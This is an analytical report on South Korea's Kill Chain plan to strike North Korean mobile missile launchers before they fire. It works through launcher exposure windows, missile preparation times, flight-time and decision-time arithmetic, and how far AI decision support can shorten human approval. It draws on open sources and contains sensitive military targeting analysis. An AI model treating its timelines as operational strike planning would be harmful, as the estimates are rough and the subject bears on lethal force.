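# Time-sensitive strikes on North Korean missile launchers: timelines, automated decision support and human judgment

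## Background: the steps from detecting a launcher to striking it

South Korea and the United States plan to destroy North Korean missile launchers in the minutes before they fire. Because the launchers are vehicles, their crews can keep them under cover until shortly before a launch. A commander who wants to strike first therefore has to decide quickly, and on little evidence, whether an attack is about to begin. South Korea's military is building software to shorten the time from the first sensor reading to impact. Part of the delay comes from moving and sorting data, and part comes from people deciding what to do.

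### The launchers

In this report, a launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile, which military texts call a transporter erector launcher (TEL). It can wait in a tunnel, drive to a firing position, fire and leave, whereas a concrete launch pad stays where a satellite last photographed it. In *Defense White Paper 2022* (2023), South Korea's Ministry of National Defense gives survival and concealment as North Korea's reasons for operating these vehicles and adding other kinds of launch platform.

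The missile force has its own command, the Strategic Force, with 13 brigades. Its older missiles, the Scuds and the Rodong, burn liquid fuel. The Scuds have ranges of 300 and 500 kilometers, and the Rodong has a range of 1,300. Since 2019 North Korea has tested a series of solid-fuel missiles, which the Ministry of National Defense expects to replace the Scuds and Rodongs. It has launched them from wheeled and tracked vehicles, trains and submarines. *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026) reports that warships were added in 2026, and notes that many of the North's claims about its weapons remain unverified.

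This variety of launchers can make it hard to tell what fired a missile. In September 2022 North Korea fired a submarine-type missile from an inland reservoir. The Asia Business Daily's *Military* (2022) reported that South Korea's military at first took it for a short-range missile from an ordinary launcher on land. Officials in Seoul later called the reservoir a desperate measure by a government that feared a preemptive strike. They may have been right, but South Korea had misidentified the launcher even though its sensors detected the missile in flight.

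Central Seoul is about 50 kilometers south of the border. North Korea keeps 70 percent of its ground forces south of a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, a port on the east coast, and its forward guns and rocket launchers can hit the capital region without ballistic missiles. Its newer launchers can do so from much farther back. In October 2026 South Korea detected about ten short-range ballistic missiles that flew about 250 kilometers from Wonsan, far enough to reach Seoul, which is less than 200 kilometers away. North Korean state media showed a 600-millimeter launcher firing that day, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea showcases 'Sniper' rocket launcher in weapons demonstration* (2026) counted the event as the North's 17th ballistic missile launch of the year.

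### The Kill Chain and its half hour

The Kill Chain is South Korea's plan, together with the forces assigned to it, for detecting an imminent North Korean missile attack and striking the launchers first. South Korea announced it in 2013, shortly before the North's third nuclear test. The defense ministry's definition also includes the command posts and support systems behind the launchers as targets, and it requires clear indicators that the North intends to use the weapons. The ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper* made the plan part of a "strategic strike system", and the liberal government of Moon Jae-in, which wanted better relations with the North, renamed it Strategic Target Strike. War on the Rocks' *Navigating South Korea's Plan for Preemption* judges the change mostly cosmetic, since Moon's government kept buying weapons for the plan. The ministry was using the name Kill Chain again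 by its 2022 white paper.

South Korea has two other plans alongside the Kill Chain. Korea Air and Missile Defense is meant to shoot down whatever the Kill Chain misses, using interceptors at several altitudes to give defenders at least two chances at each missile. Jhoo (2026) reported in *S. Korea deploys next-generation missile defense system as N. Korean threat escalates* that South Korea added a new system to this defense in August 2026. Under Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, South Korea would strike North Korea's leaders after a nuclear or other major attack by the North. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, the two offensive plans differ in that retaliation aims at regime change, while the Kill Chain excludes that goal to contain escalation.

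The defense ministry aims to detect a launcher, identify it, decide whether to strike and carry out the strike in under thirty minutes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *South Korea's Revitalized "Three-Axis" System*. This figure is a goal, not a measured result. All four steps share this time, so a slow identification leaves less time for the decision.

### One launcher, six steps

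US forces divide the same work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The fullest public account is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A later manual for all the services, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is not public. In this doctrine a missile launcher is a standard example of a time-sensitive target, meaning one that forces must strike quickly because it is dangerous or will soon move or hide. The Joint Chiefs describe such targets as "normally known but not located". Planners know that the launcher exists and what it looks like, but not where it is. They can still decide weeks ahead which weapon would destroy it and who may approve the attack.

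Suppose that, during a crisis, a wheeled launcher leaves a tunnel in the hills behind Wonsan.

**Find.** Intelligence officers map likely hiding places and firing positions in advance and assign sensors to watch them. South Korea uses high-altitude drones to take pictures and ground, sea and air stations to intercept signals, and has long relied on American reconnaissance aircraft as well. Suppose one of these detects a long vehicle on a road that was empty an hour ago. An analyst or an image-analysis program flags it. At this stage it is only an "emerging target". Staff may dismiss it as a fuel truck, keep watching it, refer it for slower, planned targeting or pass it on for rapid attack.

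**Fix.** Sensor operators turn more instruments on the vehicle to identify it and locate it precisely. Analysts compare its shape and emissions with those of known launchers. This step should produce a positive identification, coordinates accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the vehicle will stay vulnerable. Identifying the vehicle as a launcher does not establish that its crew is about to fire, which is the harder part of the problem for a strike before launch.

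**Track.** Operators keep the launcher in view, switching between sensors if necessary. If they lose it when it drives into a second tunnel, they usually have to repeat the fix, and sometimes the find as well. Meanwhile, the crew can continue preparing inside the tunnel.

In the **target** step, the work passes from sensors to staff officers. They check that striking the launcher would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians and what a chemical or nuclear warhead might release. They choose a weapon and clear its path of friendly aircraft. A commander then approves or refuses the attack. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this step can take a long time, and they allow staff to begin it before the earlier steps are finished.

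In the **engage** step, the order goes to a pilot or a missile battery, who must receive and understand it. South Korean crews practice this step often. Kadidal reports in *South Korean F-35s training to destroy North Korean ICBM launchers* that four F-35A fighters trained to bomb mock launchers after a North Korean intercontinental missile test, and NK News' *ROK trains to strike North Korean missile launcher, hours after ICBM test* (2024) describes an F-15K hitting a mock launcher with a guided bomb. Mock launchers on a firing range are not hidden, so these drills rehearse the strike but provide little evidence about detection. After the order, controllers are supposed to keep checking the target's identification in case something changes.

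In the **assess** step, sensors observe the target area again, and analysts confirm whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. This initial assessment normally provides too little evidence to recommend a second attack, though a commander may authorize one after a clear miss.

Sensor-to-shooter time is the time from a sensor's first detection of the target to the firing of a weapon at it. It ends partway through the engage step and does not include the weapon's flight. South Korea's thirty-minute goal covers the time up to the strike, so it seems to include at least part of that flight, and comparisons of the two figures need to account for the difference.

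According to the Joint Chiefs, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely mostly on sensors, while targeting and engaging take up labor and decision-making. Faster image analysis can therefore speed up the early steps but leave approval as slow as before. To speed up approval, the Joint Chiefs mainly recommend that commanders make as many decisions as possible in advance, and explain their priorities and tolerance for risk well enough that an officer on the scene can act without asking. In a major war, for example, a commander might accept more danger to civilians in order to strike weapons of mass destruction sooner. Deciding in advance saves time, but these decisions concern launchers in general, so the officer still has to judge whether they apply to a particular vehicle.

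In 2023 South Korea's defense ministry contrasted the Kill Chain, which proceeds stage by stage, with a planned "Kill Web" that would let field officers change the initial target as the situation changed. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the Kill Web would also use cyberattacks and electronic warfare to stop a missile before launch.

### Before launch, after launch and in open war

The defense ministry speaks of destroying the North's missile systems "before and after launch", but these are very different decisions. Only a strike before launch can stop the first missile. The commander has to base that strike on a forecast that an attack is coming, before any launch has confirmed it, and if the forecast is wrong, South Korea will have started the fighting.

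A missile launch reveals the launcher's position. South Korea is developing early-warning satellites that can identify launch points, partly so that its forces can strike back sooner. If the missile is heading for a South Korean city, South Korea no longer has to judge whether an attack is coming. The launcher is now empty, and its crew will probably try to reach cover and reload. Destroying it can prevent another launch, but the missile already in flight is left to missile defense. South Korea demonstrated a fast response in November 2017, when its forces fired several precision missiles six minutes after a North Korean intercontinental launch, as NK News reported. This was a drill, however, and the forces did not have to track a real launcher back to its tunnel.

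Wartime strikes on fixed sites are the least hurried of the three, because tunnel entrances, depots and command bunkers do not move and staff can work out the aim points in peacetime. The ministry calls attacks on such infrastructure "disruption" and reserves "destruction" for attacks on missiles and launchers. It plans to use mainly ground-launched missiles against fixed targets, and fighters with long-range air-to-surface missiles against mobile ones. The three-layer missile attack described in The War Zone's *South Korea Reveals Plan to Hit The North* belongs to this wartime setting.

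Even when a target is fixed, an attacker may feel pressure to strike early. Arms Control Wonk's *KTSSMing Them Softly* (2026) describes more than 300 South Korean short-range missiles at three fixed sites, which South Korea's top officer presented as an answer to the North's long-range artillery. The article argues that the South more likely plans to fire first, because North Korea could destroy those sites with nuclear weapons. If so, the pressure to strike early comes partly from the vulnerability of South Korea's own missiles, and better tracking of launchers would not remove that pressure.

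### Software that informs, recommends or fires

These steps can be automated to three degrees. In the first, software informs a person by collecting and sorting data, and the person decides what the data mean. South Korea's ministry is developing such a system, which uses AI to combine satellite and aerial images so that leaders can follow events in real time. It fits best in the find, fix and track steps.

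Some software recommends that an object be identified as a launcher or that a particular battery fire at it, but a person still gives the order. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes a South Korean army exercise in October 2026 in which reconnaissance drones found simulated enemy positions, an AI decision-support system recommended weapons, and a battalion commander then ordered mortar and drone strikes. Recommending weapons is part of the target step, which involves the most staff work. However, the exercise assumed that war had already begun, and choosing a weapon for a known enemy position is much easier than judging whether a launcher is about to fire.

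Some software can launch attacks without a further human order once someone has switched it on. Some warships carry guns that can work this way against incoming missiles, because the crew would have only seconds to react. Unmanned weapons are not necessarily this automated. The attack drones in the October exercise had no pilots aboard, but they still waited for the battalion commander's order. The ministry's *Defense Innovation 4.0* lists an "AI-based decision and unmanned strike system" among its plans for the Kill Chain and the two plans alongside it, but the phrase does not specify who or what would give the order to strike.

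The distinction between informing and recommending is not always clear. A program that ranks fifty vehicles by their resemblance to a launcher makes no formal recommendation, but an officer with only four minutes will look at the top of the list and may never get to the rest.

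## How long a North Korean launcher is exposed before it fires

The time an officer has to decide on a strike depends first on how much work the launcher's crew must do in the open. The exposure window is the time between a launcher becoming visible to sensors and its missile leaving the ground. Analysts more often publish the preparation time. The exposure window can be shorter than this because crews can do part of their preparation under cover, or longer because the drive to the firing position can expose them before preparation starts.

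### From the tunnel to the firing position

North Korea keeps its short- and medium-range missiles in underground shelters. When an alert comes, the launchers drive to a servicing point and then to a preselected launch point fairly close to the base, according to *Training Day*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI.

CSIS studied satellite images of Kal-gol, a base 125 kilometers north of Seoul that probably houses Scuds, to see where a launcher's journey would start. The base has six large tunnels with entrances nine meters wide and doors that open outward. About 17 meters in front of each entrance, a bank of rock and earth 10 to 15 meters high protects it from artillery and air attack. Between two of the entrances is a building with earth-covered shelters, which launchers can drive through while crews check the missiles. A satellite passing at the right moment could photograph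 an open door or a vehicle outside it, but not any checks made under the roof.

The gap between the door and the bank is large enough for a launcher to fire from in an emergency, after driving almost no distance. Under North Korean doctrine, however, launchers and their support vehicles disperse from the base in wartime. This protects them from an attack on the base but exposes them on the road.

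How conspicuous launchers are on the road depends partly on the missile's fuel. Crews usually move older liquid-fuel missiles empty, with fuel and oxidizer following in separate trucks. CSIS's *A Solid Move Towards DPRK Second Strike Capability* cites American image analysts who compared two Chinese missiles in the 1980s. The liquid-fuel DF-3 needed about 30 support trucks, while the solid-fuel DF-21 would need around six vehicles, including the launcher.

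A launcher's exposure also depends on where it can drive. Analysts expected the wheeled launchers of two early North Korean long-range designs to keep to a few hundred kilometers of paved road. The launcher for the Pukguksong-2, a solid-fuel missile tested in February 2017, has tracks and can use dirt roads or open ground, so sensors have far more terrain to cover. The Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea's Missile Program and What Comes Next* adds that tracked launchers look different from wheeled ones in satellite images and probably have more difficulty on steep slopes.

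Even a conspicuous convoy can be detected only while a sensor is covering it. The War Zone's *N. Korea Posts On-Board Film Of Missile Flight* points out that a satellite takes a snapshot and follows a predictable path, so a crew that knows when it will pass overhead can drive between passes. A drone can watch continuously if it can get close enough and survive there.

At the launch point the crew parks and steadies the vehicle, fuels the missile if it needs fuel, raises it and fires. Fueling has been the most useful of these steps to South Korean and American forces. Jung reports in *North Korea's latest weapons test aims to undermine kill chain system* that they have anticipated long-range launches by watching for vehicles and people handling liquid fuel. A raised missile is easier to recognize than a covered one, but by then the crew may have little left to do before firing.

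Once a launcher fires, striking it can no longer stop that missile, and the crew drives off to hide or reload. South Korean intelligence reported 27 Scuds at the Kal-gol unit in 1996. CSIS interprets this as nine launchers, each with one missile ready and two in reserve. A launcher that survived after its first launch would have to come into the open twice more to fire its other two missiles.

### Preparation times by missile

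Most published times are for missiles that other countries built, and they are not all measured from the same starting point. CSIS collected several to show what the Pukguksong-2 would change. *The Reason Kim Jong-un Shouted "Will Suffer Extreme Fear"*, in The Asia Business Daily, gives a fueling time for North Korea's liquid-fuel intercontinental missiles.

| Missile | Fuel | Reported time | Basis |
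|---|---|---|---|
| DF-3 (China) | Liquid | At least 2 to 2.5 hours, without the drive | Published reports, in CSIS |
| Early Soviet Scud | Liquid | About 1 hour for fueling, plus time to set up and fire | Soviet staff academy lectures, in CSIS |
| Scud with Iraqi crews | Liquid | Under 30 minutes | Later reports, in CSIS |
| North Korean short- and medium-range missiles | Liquid | About 30 minutes at the launch point | Estimate by RUSI |
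| North Korean intercontinental missiles | Liquid | Over 1 hour for fueling | News report in The Asia Business Daily |
| Tochka (Soviet; model for the North's KN-02) | Solid | About 16 minutes to move and fire | Manufacturer's figure, in CSIS |
| DF-21 (China) | Solid | 15 to 20 minutes | Reference listing, in CSIS |
| Pukguksong-2 | Solid | 15 to 45 minutes | Estimate by CSIS after one test |

None of these figures comes from a timed North Korean launch under wartime conditions. The Tochka's manufacturer had a reason to publish a flattering figure, and the range of preparation times for the Pukguksong-2 is so wide that its upper end exceeds the time an Iraqi crew needed to prepare a liquid-fuel Scud. Fuel type alone does not determine preparation time, since the Iraqis prepared a Scud in about half the time given in the Soviet lectures for fueling one.

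Estimates are vaguer still for the solid-fuel missiles that matter most to Seoul, the short-range KN-23 and its relatives, which North Korea calls the Hwasong-11 series. In February 2023, a South Korean research group quoted by The Asia Business Daily said the North's solid-fuel short-range missiles could fire immediately on reaching the launch site, and it called the South's means of striking them "extremely insufficient". "Immediately" is a judgment rather than a measured time, and the crew still has to stop and ready the missile. The closest available figure is the 16 minutes for the Tochka, an older missile of the same general kind. Analysts have also described a faster launch for the Hwasong-18, the solid-fuel intercontinental missile that North Korea first tested in April 2023, without giving a time.

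Observers have watched some North Korean launches, but these were tests of large liquid-fuel missiles. American personnel watched the first Hwasong-14 intercontinental test for 70 minutes on July 4, 2017, while Kim Jong Un walked around the launch pad smoking, according to The Independent's *The US had a clear shot at killing Kim Jong-un*. The second test came on July 28. The United States had watched the site for weeks, had seen preparations in the last 24 hours and was highly confident of a launch about four hours ahead, according to a US government source cited in The Diplomat's *What the US Knew About North Korea's Second ICBM Launch* (2017). It was confident partly because the North Koreans had set up a viewing area for Kim and other officials. A crew expecting an air strike would not do this, so the 70-minute and four-hour figures are better read as the long end of the range.

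In February 2023 North Korea staged what it called a "sudden launching drill" with another liquid-fuel missile, the Hwasong-15. SpaceWar's *North Korea says it fired ICBM as warning to US, Seoul* (2023) reports that Kim Jong Un gave the order at 8 a.m. and that the missile launched at 5:22 p.m. Soo Kim, a former CIA analyst, told the news agency AFP, in a report that SpaceWar carried, that this was "a long time" and could point to trouble launching in a realistic situation. That may be right, but the nine hours are counted from the order, not from when a sensor could first have detected the launcher, which may have spent most of that time indoors.

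South Korea aims to detect and strike a launcher within 30 minutes. That is fast enough if the launcher spends an hour fueling, but if it is exposed for only 16 minutes, sensors would have to find it well before it reaches its firing position.

### Solid fuel, and liquid fuel sealed in at the factory

Manufacturers cast the propellant into a solid-fuel missile when they build it. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compared such a missile to a firecracker in SpaceWar's *North Korea's solid-fuel ICBM* (2023). The crew of a traditional liquid-fuel missile must pump in fuel and oxidizer before launch, then fire it fairly soon. Solid fuel removes the fueling delay, the fuel trucks and the pressure to fire once the tanks are full. However, solid propellant can degrade in storage if handled poorly, and the missile may then fail.

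The Hwasong-18 test set off a public argument over whether solid-fuel missiles had defeated the Kill Chain. South Korea's defense ministry dismissed the idea as "excessive worry", in the words of The Korea Times' *New NK solid-fuel ICBM appears aimed at breaking through Seoul-US deterrence efforts* (2023). The ministry said the test came at a middle stage of development and the missile needed more time and work. In the Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over Kill Chain Neutralization?*, a military official said South Korea's defenses were evolving beyond their original design to include real-time detection across the whole of the North. Kim Jong-dae of the Yonsei Institute for North Korean Studies disagreed, telling AFP in a report carried by SpaceWar that solid-fuel missiles would show no signs of launch preparation to confirm.

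The ministry's first argument overlooked missiles that could hit South Korea. An unfinished intercontinental missile was mainly a worry for the United States, but Jung had reported months earlier that the North had developed the KN-23, KN-24 and KN-25, all solid-fuel and able to hit much of South Korea. The second argument is more relevant, but it describes detection that the South was still working toward. Kim Jong-dae's opposing claim is too strong. A road-mobile solid-fuel launcher still has to leave its shelter, drive and ready its missile, so it gives fewer and briefer signs of a launch, but it still gives some.

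Liquid fuel no longer guarantees a long window either. Scuds burn kerosene with a form of nitric acid so corrosive that crews cannot leave it in the missile for long. The Hwasong-12, -14, -15 and -17 use a different pair of liquids, which keep much better. North Korea can therefore fuel these missiles months or even years before launch, according to *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program* (Wertz and Lewis, 2013, updated by Lewis in 2024). Since 2022 North Korea has said that it seals the fuel in, a practice it calls "ampulization". If its deployed missiles work this way, the hour of fueling in the table takes place in a factory or a tunnel, where no satellite can see it, and the launcher drives out with the missile already fueled. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, and a planner who assumes it is false may overestimate the launcher's exposure by an hour.

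### Silos, trains, submarines and salvos

North Korea has also fired missiles from vehicles, submarines and trains. Japan's Ministry of Defense judged in 2023 that the North was trying to strengthen its capacity for surprise attacks whose signs are hard to detect.

A missile in a silo, an underground launch tube, does not have to be driven to a launch site and gives no visual clue before launch. It therefore has no exposure window like a mobile launcher's, although the silo is fixed and an attacker can find it in peacetime. Photographs of a KN-23 launch in March 2023 showed flame rising in a V on both sides of the missile, a pattern typical of a silo launch. NK News' *North Korea's new silo-based missile raises risk of prompt preemptive strikes* treated the launch as the North's first from a silo and warned that silos would let the North fire at a moment's notice.

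38 North's *North Korea "Tactical Nuke" Drill* (2023) casts doubt on the idea that the missile was launched from a silo. The missile is about 7.5 meters long, but the hole in the satellite images may have been only a meter deep, and North Korea had only about 18 days to dig the hole. The missile more likely came from a launcher parked in the clearing around it. The article also calls it highly unrealistic for North Korea to move a large share of its missiles into silos, because the country already has scores of road launchers and has long understood how vulnerable fixed missiles are.

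Trains are a more practical way to hide. North Korea fired a KN-23 from a railcar in September 2021, and RUSI's researchers traced the launch to a line in the central mountains with dozens of tunnels. A train can carry a ready solid-fuel missile between tunnels faster than a truck could, and it looks much like other rail traffic. CSIS's *What is the Significance of North Korea's Rail-mobile Ballistic Missile Launcher?* counts hundreds of tunnels across the network and suggests that sanctions sped up North Korea's interest in rail by making heavy launch vehicles scarce. However, a railcar cannot leave the track, which an air force can bomb. Trains also suit the North's solid-fuel missiles best, because vibration is dangerous for some liquid propellants. The Soviet Union rejected liquid fuel for its own rail missile for that reason.

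Underwater launchers avoid the visible drive altogether. Wertz and Lewis write that the reservoir launch came from a canister on the lake bed, and they record, as of 2024, ballistic missile launches from what appears to be a single submarine. On October 14, 2026, North Korea tested two types of cruise missile that it said came from a submarine, though Yi notes that the exact underwater platform remains unconfirmed. One or two submarines would be a small part of the force, and their departure from port gives the allies a different kind of warning.

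Ordinary road launchers have become harder to counter mainly because North Korea has so many. In a salvo, each launcher is exposed for as long as it would be alone, but the exposure times overlap. Suppose four launchers come out together, each 15 minutes from firing, and one team of analysts needs five minutes to identify each vehicle. The team would finish identifying the third launcher just as all four fired, before it could start on the fourth.

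North Korea practices firing missiles in groups. On October 29, 2026, it fired around a dozen from Wonsan, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires around dozen short-range ballistic missiles toward East Sea* (2026), and early on November 4 it fired several more from Sondok, in the province to the north. The Sondok missiles flew less than 300 kilometers. An analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires multiple missiles toward East Sea* (2026) thought they were Hwasong-11 Ra missiles, a close-range type that English-language analysts call the Hwasong-11D. In August 2024 Kim Jong Un presided over the delivery of 250 launchers for this type to frontline units, enough for about 1,000 missiles by Arms Control Wonk's count. At four missiles per vehicle, three trucks could fire a salvo of a dozen.

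Missile testing and production are increasing. Yi counts 16 ballistic missile launches in 2026 through October 12, compared with six in all of 2025. Van Diepen (2026), in *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles*, describes a plan from June to multiply production capacity for ballistic and cruise missiles by 2.5 over five years, probably mostly for conventional warheads. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korean truck plant exposed as missile launcher factory*, found from state media images that a factory Kim had said was mass-producing cargo trucks is making a modular vehicle that can launch either short-range nuclear missiles or rockets. If one chassis carries both, an analyst who recognizes the vehicle may still not know which it is about to fire.

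North Korea also continues to work on longer-range weapons. Panda (2026), *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*, called a launch on October 3 the North's most significant unveiling of a strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20 intercontinental missile in 2025. North Korea apparently tested another long-range missile engine in November, based on satellite images in Zwirko (2026), *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*.

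### Warning time after launch

Once the missile has left the ground, its flight time sets the limit on any warning. A simple model gives the scale. Assume a flat earth, no air resistance, and a missile that reaches full speed at once and then coasts. It goes farthest for a given speed v when it leaves at 45 degrees, and its range is then R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. It stays in the air for √2 × v/g. Replacing v with √(gR) gives the flight time for this minimum-energy path:

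t = √(2R/g)

A missile takes about 100 seconds to fly 50 kilometers, roughly the distance from the border to central Seoul. From Kal-gol, at 125 kilometers, it takes about 160 seconds, and over 200 kilometers about 200. Flight time increases with the square root of distance, so a launcher has to move four times as far back to double the warning.

Unlike the missile in this model, a real one takes time to accelerate, which lengthens the flight. The earth's curvature also matters over long distances. The shape of the path makes the biggest difference, because flight time in the model depends only on the peak height h, as t = √(8h/g). A minimum-energy flight of 250 kilometers peaks at about 62 kilometers and lasts about 226 seconds. If the missile covers the same distance but peaks at 40 kilometers, a height that RUSI gives for the KN-23, the flight lasts about 181 seconds. The KN-23 can also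 maneuver in the atmosphere, which formulas like this don't account for. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance notes that its low path makes it harder to detect as well as quicker to arrive.

Test flights can also greatly overstate warning time, because North Korea often fires its long-range missiles almost straight up so that they land nearby. The Hwasong-15 in the February 2023 drill climbed to 5,768.5 kilometers and traveled 989 kilometers in 4,015 seconds (about 67 minutes), according to North Korean figures in The Korea Times. The formula gives about 450 seconds for that distance on a minimum-energy path, so the test doesn't show how much warning Japan or South Korea would get in an attack.

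Sensors may also lose or misjudge a missile in flight. Yi reports that the track of a suspected ballistic missile disappeared shortly after launch on April 7, 2026. North Korea said the missile tested on October 3 flew about 1,000 kilometers, while South Korea put the distance at more than 700 kilometers and Japan at about 680. North Korea also claimed that the missile used AI to change course at low altitude. New Vision's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026) reports that South Korea replied that the allies could have detected and intercepted it.

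People on the ground get less warning than the full flight time, because a sensor has to detect the missile, a computer has to work out where it is heading, and an alert has to reach those in its path. If that took 40 seconds, people in central Seoul would have about a minute before a missile fired from just across the border arrived.

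## How long an allied strike takes, and how many launchers it would stop

When South Korean planners first discussed the Kill Chain in 2010, they assumed that most North Korean missiles were old Soviet designs that took up to 40 minutes to fuel and launch, according to analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s risky ‘Kill Chain’ plans to counter North Korea nuclear threat*. A strike completed in 30 minutes could have arrived up to ten minutes before launch. Newer missiles need less preparation, so it now matters how much of the 30 minutes is taken up by people, software and the weapon's flight.

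### Where the thirty minutes go

Press accounts divide the half hour for a strike into one minute to detect a launcher, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike. More authoritative sources give only the total. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the half hour to the defense ministry, and *A study on measure of North Korea's nuclear terror threat* (Kim, 2016) gives a single figure for everything from detection to strike. Cha and Yang (2023), in *3축체계의 발전 방향* ("Directions for Developing the Three-Axis System"), put the time at about 30 minutes and cite a 2003 article in the American *Air Force Magazine*, published ten years before South Korea announced the Kill Chain. They also write that South Korea modeled the plan on American methods. The half hour may therefore have begun as an American benchmark rather than an estimate of how long a North Korean crew needs.

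If the press figures are roughly right, the strike takes 25 of the 30 minutes, enough for seven minutes of weapon preparation and an 18-minute cruise missile flight. Software that detected and identified a launcher instantly would save only two minutes. The commander and the political leadership would have three minutes to decide. In *Seoul faces conundrum over option of North Korea preemptive strike*, Yang Uk, the second Asan author, called that decision "both a military and a political resolution".

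Analysts have since proposed much shorter times. In the same article Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University, estimated that solid-fuel missiles leave South Korea 15 minutes for the whole sequence. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network told the South China Morning Post that a mobile launcher can fire a KN-23 in five minutes. Cha and Yang accept that a 30-minute strike will not work against solid-fuel missiles. They expect the planned Kill Web to cut the time to a few minutes, though that is their forecast and not an official goal. Each service now runs its own strike weapons, so time is lost when one service cannot attack and another has to take over. The Kill Web would connect many sensors and weapons so that any suitable pair could work together.

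The South Korean paper *Kill-Chain and KAMD* (2013) also rated the original plan's feasibility as low, even if the ministry bought everything on its list, because the sensors, command systems and weapons had to work both individually and together. For example, if a strike depends on five things that each work 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, it succeeds 59 percent of the time.

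### The time left for a decision

Decision time is what remains of the exposure window after the other steps:

decision time = exposure window − detection delay − identification − weapon preparation − weapon flight

The table below works this out for two windows. The first, 60 minutes, is about how long a crew needs to fuel an older liquid-fuel missile in the open. The second, 16 minutes, is the manufacturer's figure for the solid-fuel Tochka. Detection and identification take one minute each, as in the press accounts. The five minutes for weapon preparation is an assumption, and a generous one, because the missile battery would have to be loaded already, or the fighter already in the air with its missile aboard. The flight times, five minutes for a ballistic missile and 18 for an air-launched cruise missile, are assumptions from Byungki Jung's *A Study on Effectiveness Analysis of K2 system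 with Weapon’s unit cost* (2017), which simulates the Kill Chain and missile defense together.

| Exposure window | Weapon | Calculation (minutes) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Ballistic missile | 60 − 1 − 1 − 5 − 5 | 48 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Cruise missile | 60 − 1 − 1 − 5 − 18 | 35 minutes |
| 16 minutes | Ballistic missile | 16 − 1 − 1 − 5 − 5 | 4 minutes |
| 16 minutes | Cruise missile | 16 − 1 − 1 − 5 − 18 | −9 minutes |

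A negative result means the weapon arrives too late even if the commander approves the strike at once. Here the cruise missile would hit the firing position nine minutes after the North Korean launch. With Lee's five-minute window, the ballistic missile's flight alone would use up all the available time.

The equation assumes that the steps happen one after another, but some can overlap. If the battery takes its five minutes to prepare the missile while the commander is still deciding, the commander has nine minutes in the 16-minute case instead of four. The cruise missile is still four minutes late. Overlapping the steps may make it harder to refuse the strike, because a crew is already aiming a missile, but it saves more time than any likely improvement in identification.

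A strike takes longer if the aircraft starts on the ground. South Korean pilots on air-defense alert must board and take off within eight minutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *8-Minute Standby Team Scrambles on Emergency Order*. Their job is to meet unidentified aircraft, so the figure is only a rough guide to how fast a strike fighter could take off. If a strike fighter took eight minutes, the cruise missile in the table would arrive at least 12 minutes late, not counting the fighter's flight to the release point.

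The one minute for detection is probably the most optimistic number in the calculation, because it assumes that a sensor is already watching the right place. Kim wrote in 2016 that South Korea's Arirang-3 satellite photographed the North twice a day, and that the South depended on the United States for 70 to 90 percent of its intelligence on the North. If a launcher came out at a random time under a clear sky, two evenly spaced passes a day would catch a 60-minute exposure about 8 percent of the time and a 16-minute exposure about 2 percent. South Korea would need 90 passes a day to guarantee one look every 16 minutes. It has since planned five surveillance satellites of its own, which would help but would still leave long gaps in coverage without aircraft and American sensors.

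Software can shorten some of these terms. It can flag a vehicle as soon as an image arrives, but only if a sensor has captured the vehicle. It can help identify the vehicle by comparing it with known launchers, and it can speed up preparation by proposing a weapon, a route and a path clear of friendly aircraft. It can shorten the missile's flight only by recommending a missile that is closer. Suppose software halved the time for detection, identification and preparation, from seven minutes in total to three and a half. In the 16-minute case, the time left to decide with the ballistic missile would rise from four minutes to seven and a half. The cruise missile would still arrive more than five minutes late.

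*미국-이란 전쟁 분석* ("Analysis of the US–Iran War"), a 2026 study from KIDA, South Korea's main defense research institute, describes the American campaign against Iran as the first in which AI coordinated every step of the strike process in seconds to minutes. KIDA also writes that the system tolerated some errors and that these harmed civilians. US forces disabled about 1,000 sites in the first 24 hours. That total does not separate buildings from moving vehicles, so it is better evidence of how quickly a force can work through a long target list than of how quickly it can find a hidden launcher.

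### Weapons and the area a launcher can reach

South Korea's main ballistic missiles for these strikes are the Hyunmoo-2A and 2B, with ranges of 300 and 500 kilometers, according to *3 military systems to counter N. Korea* (Jun, 2016). The flight-time formula from the previous section gives about four minutes for 300 kilometers and a little over five for 500, which agrees well with Jung's assumption. American and South Korean crews also have ATACMS, a US ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometers.

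The cruise missiles are slower. F-15K fighters carry the German-Swedish Taurus, which flies up to 500 kilometers and lets the pilot stay outside North Korean airspace. South Korea ordered 170 of the missiles in 2013. The Hyunmoo-3 has a range of 1,000 kilometers, but it would take more than an hour to fly that far at the speed Jung assumed for a missile of that range.

South Korea bought many of these weapons to hit fixed targets. According to *South Korea Reveals Plan to Hit The North* (Trevithick, 2017), the army's 2017 plan assigned the Hyunmoo-2 to nuclear sites, including underground ones, and a shorter-range missile to rocket batteries and missile sites. The army told the National Assembly that it was confident of destroying the North's front-line artillery, but expressed no such confidence about the North's ballistic missiles.

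A vehicle can drive away while a weapon is on its way. If a launcher moves at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, and can go in any direction, it is somewhere in a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

At 30 kilometers per hour, a launcher covers 2.5 kilometers in five minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 square kilometers. In 18 minutes it covers nine kilometers, and the circle grows to 254 square kilometers. The area increases with the square of the time, so a weapon that takes twice as long to arrive leaves four times the area to search.

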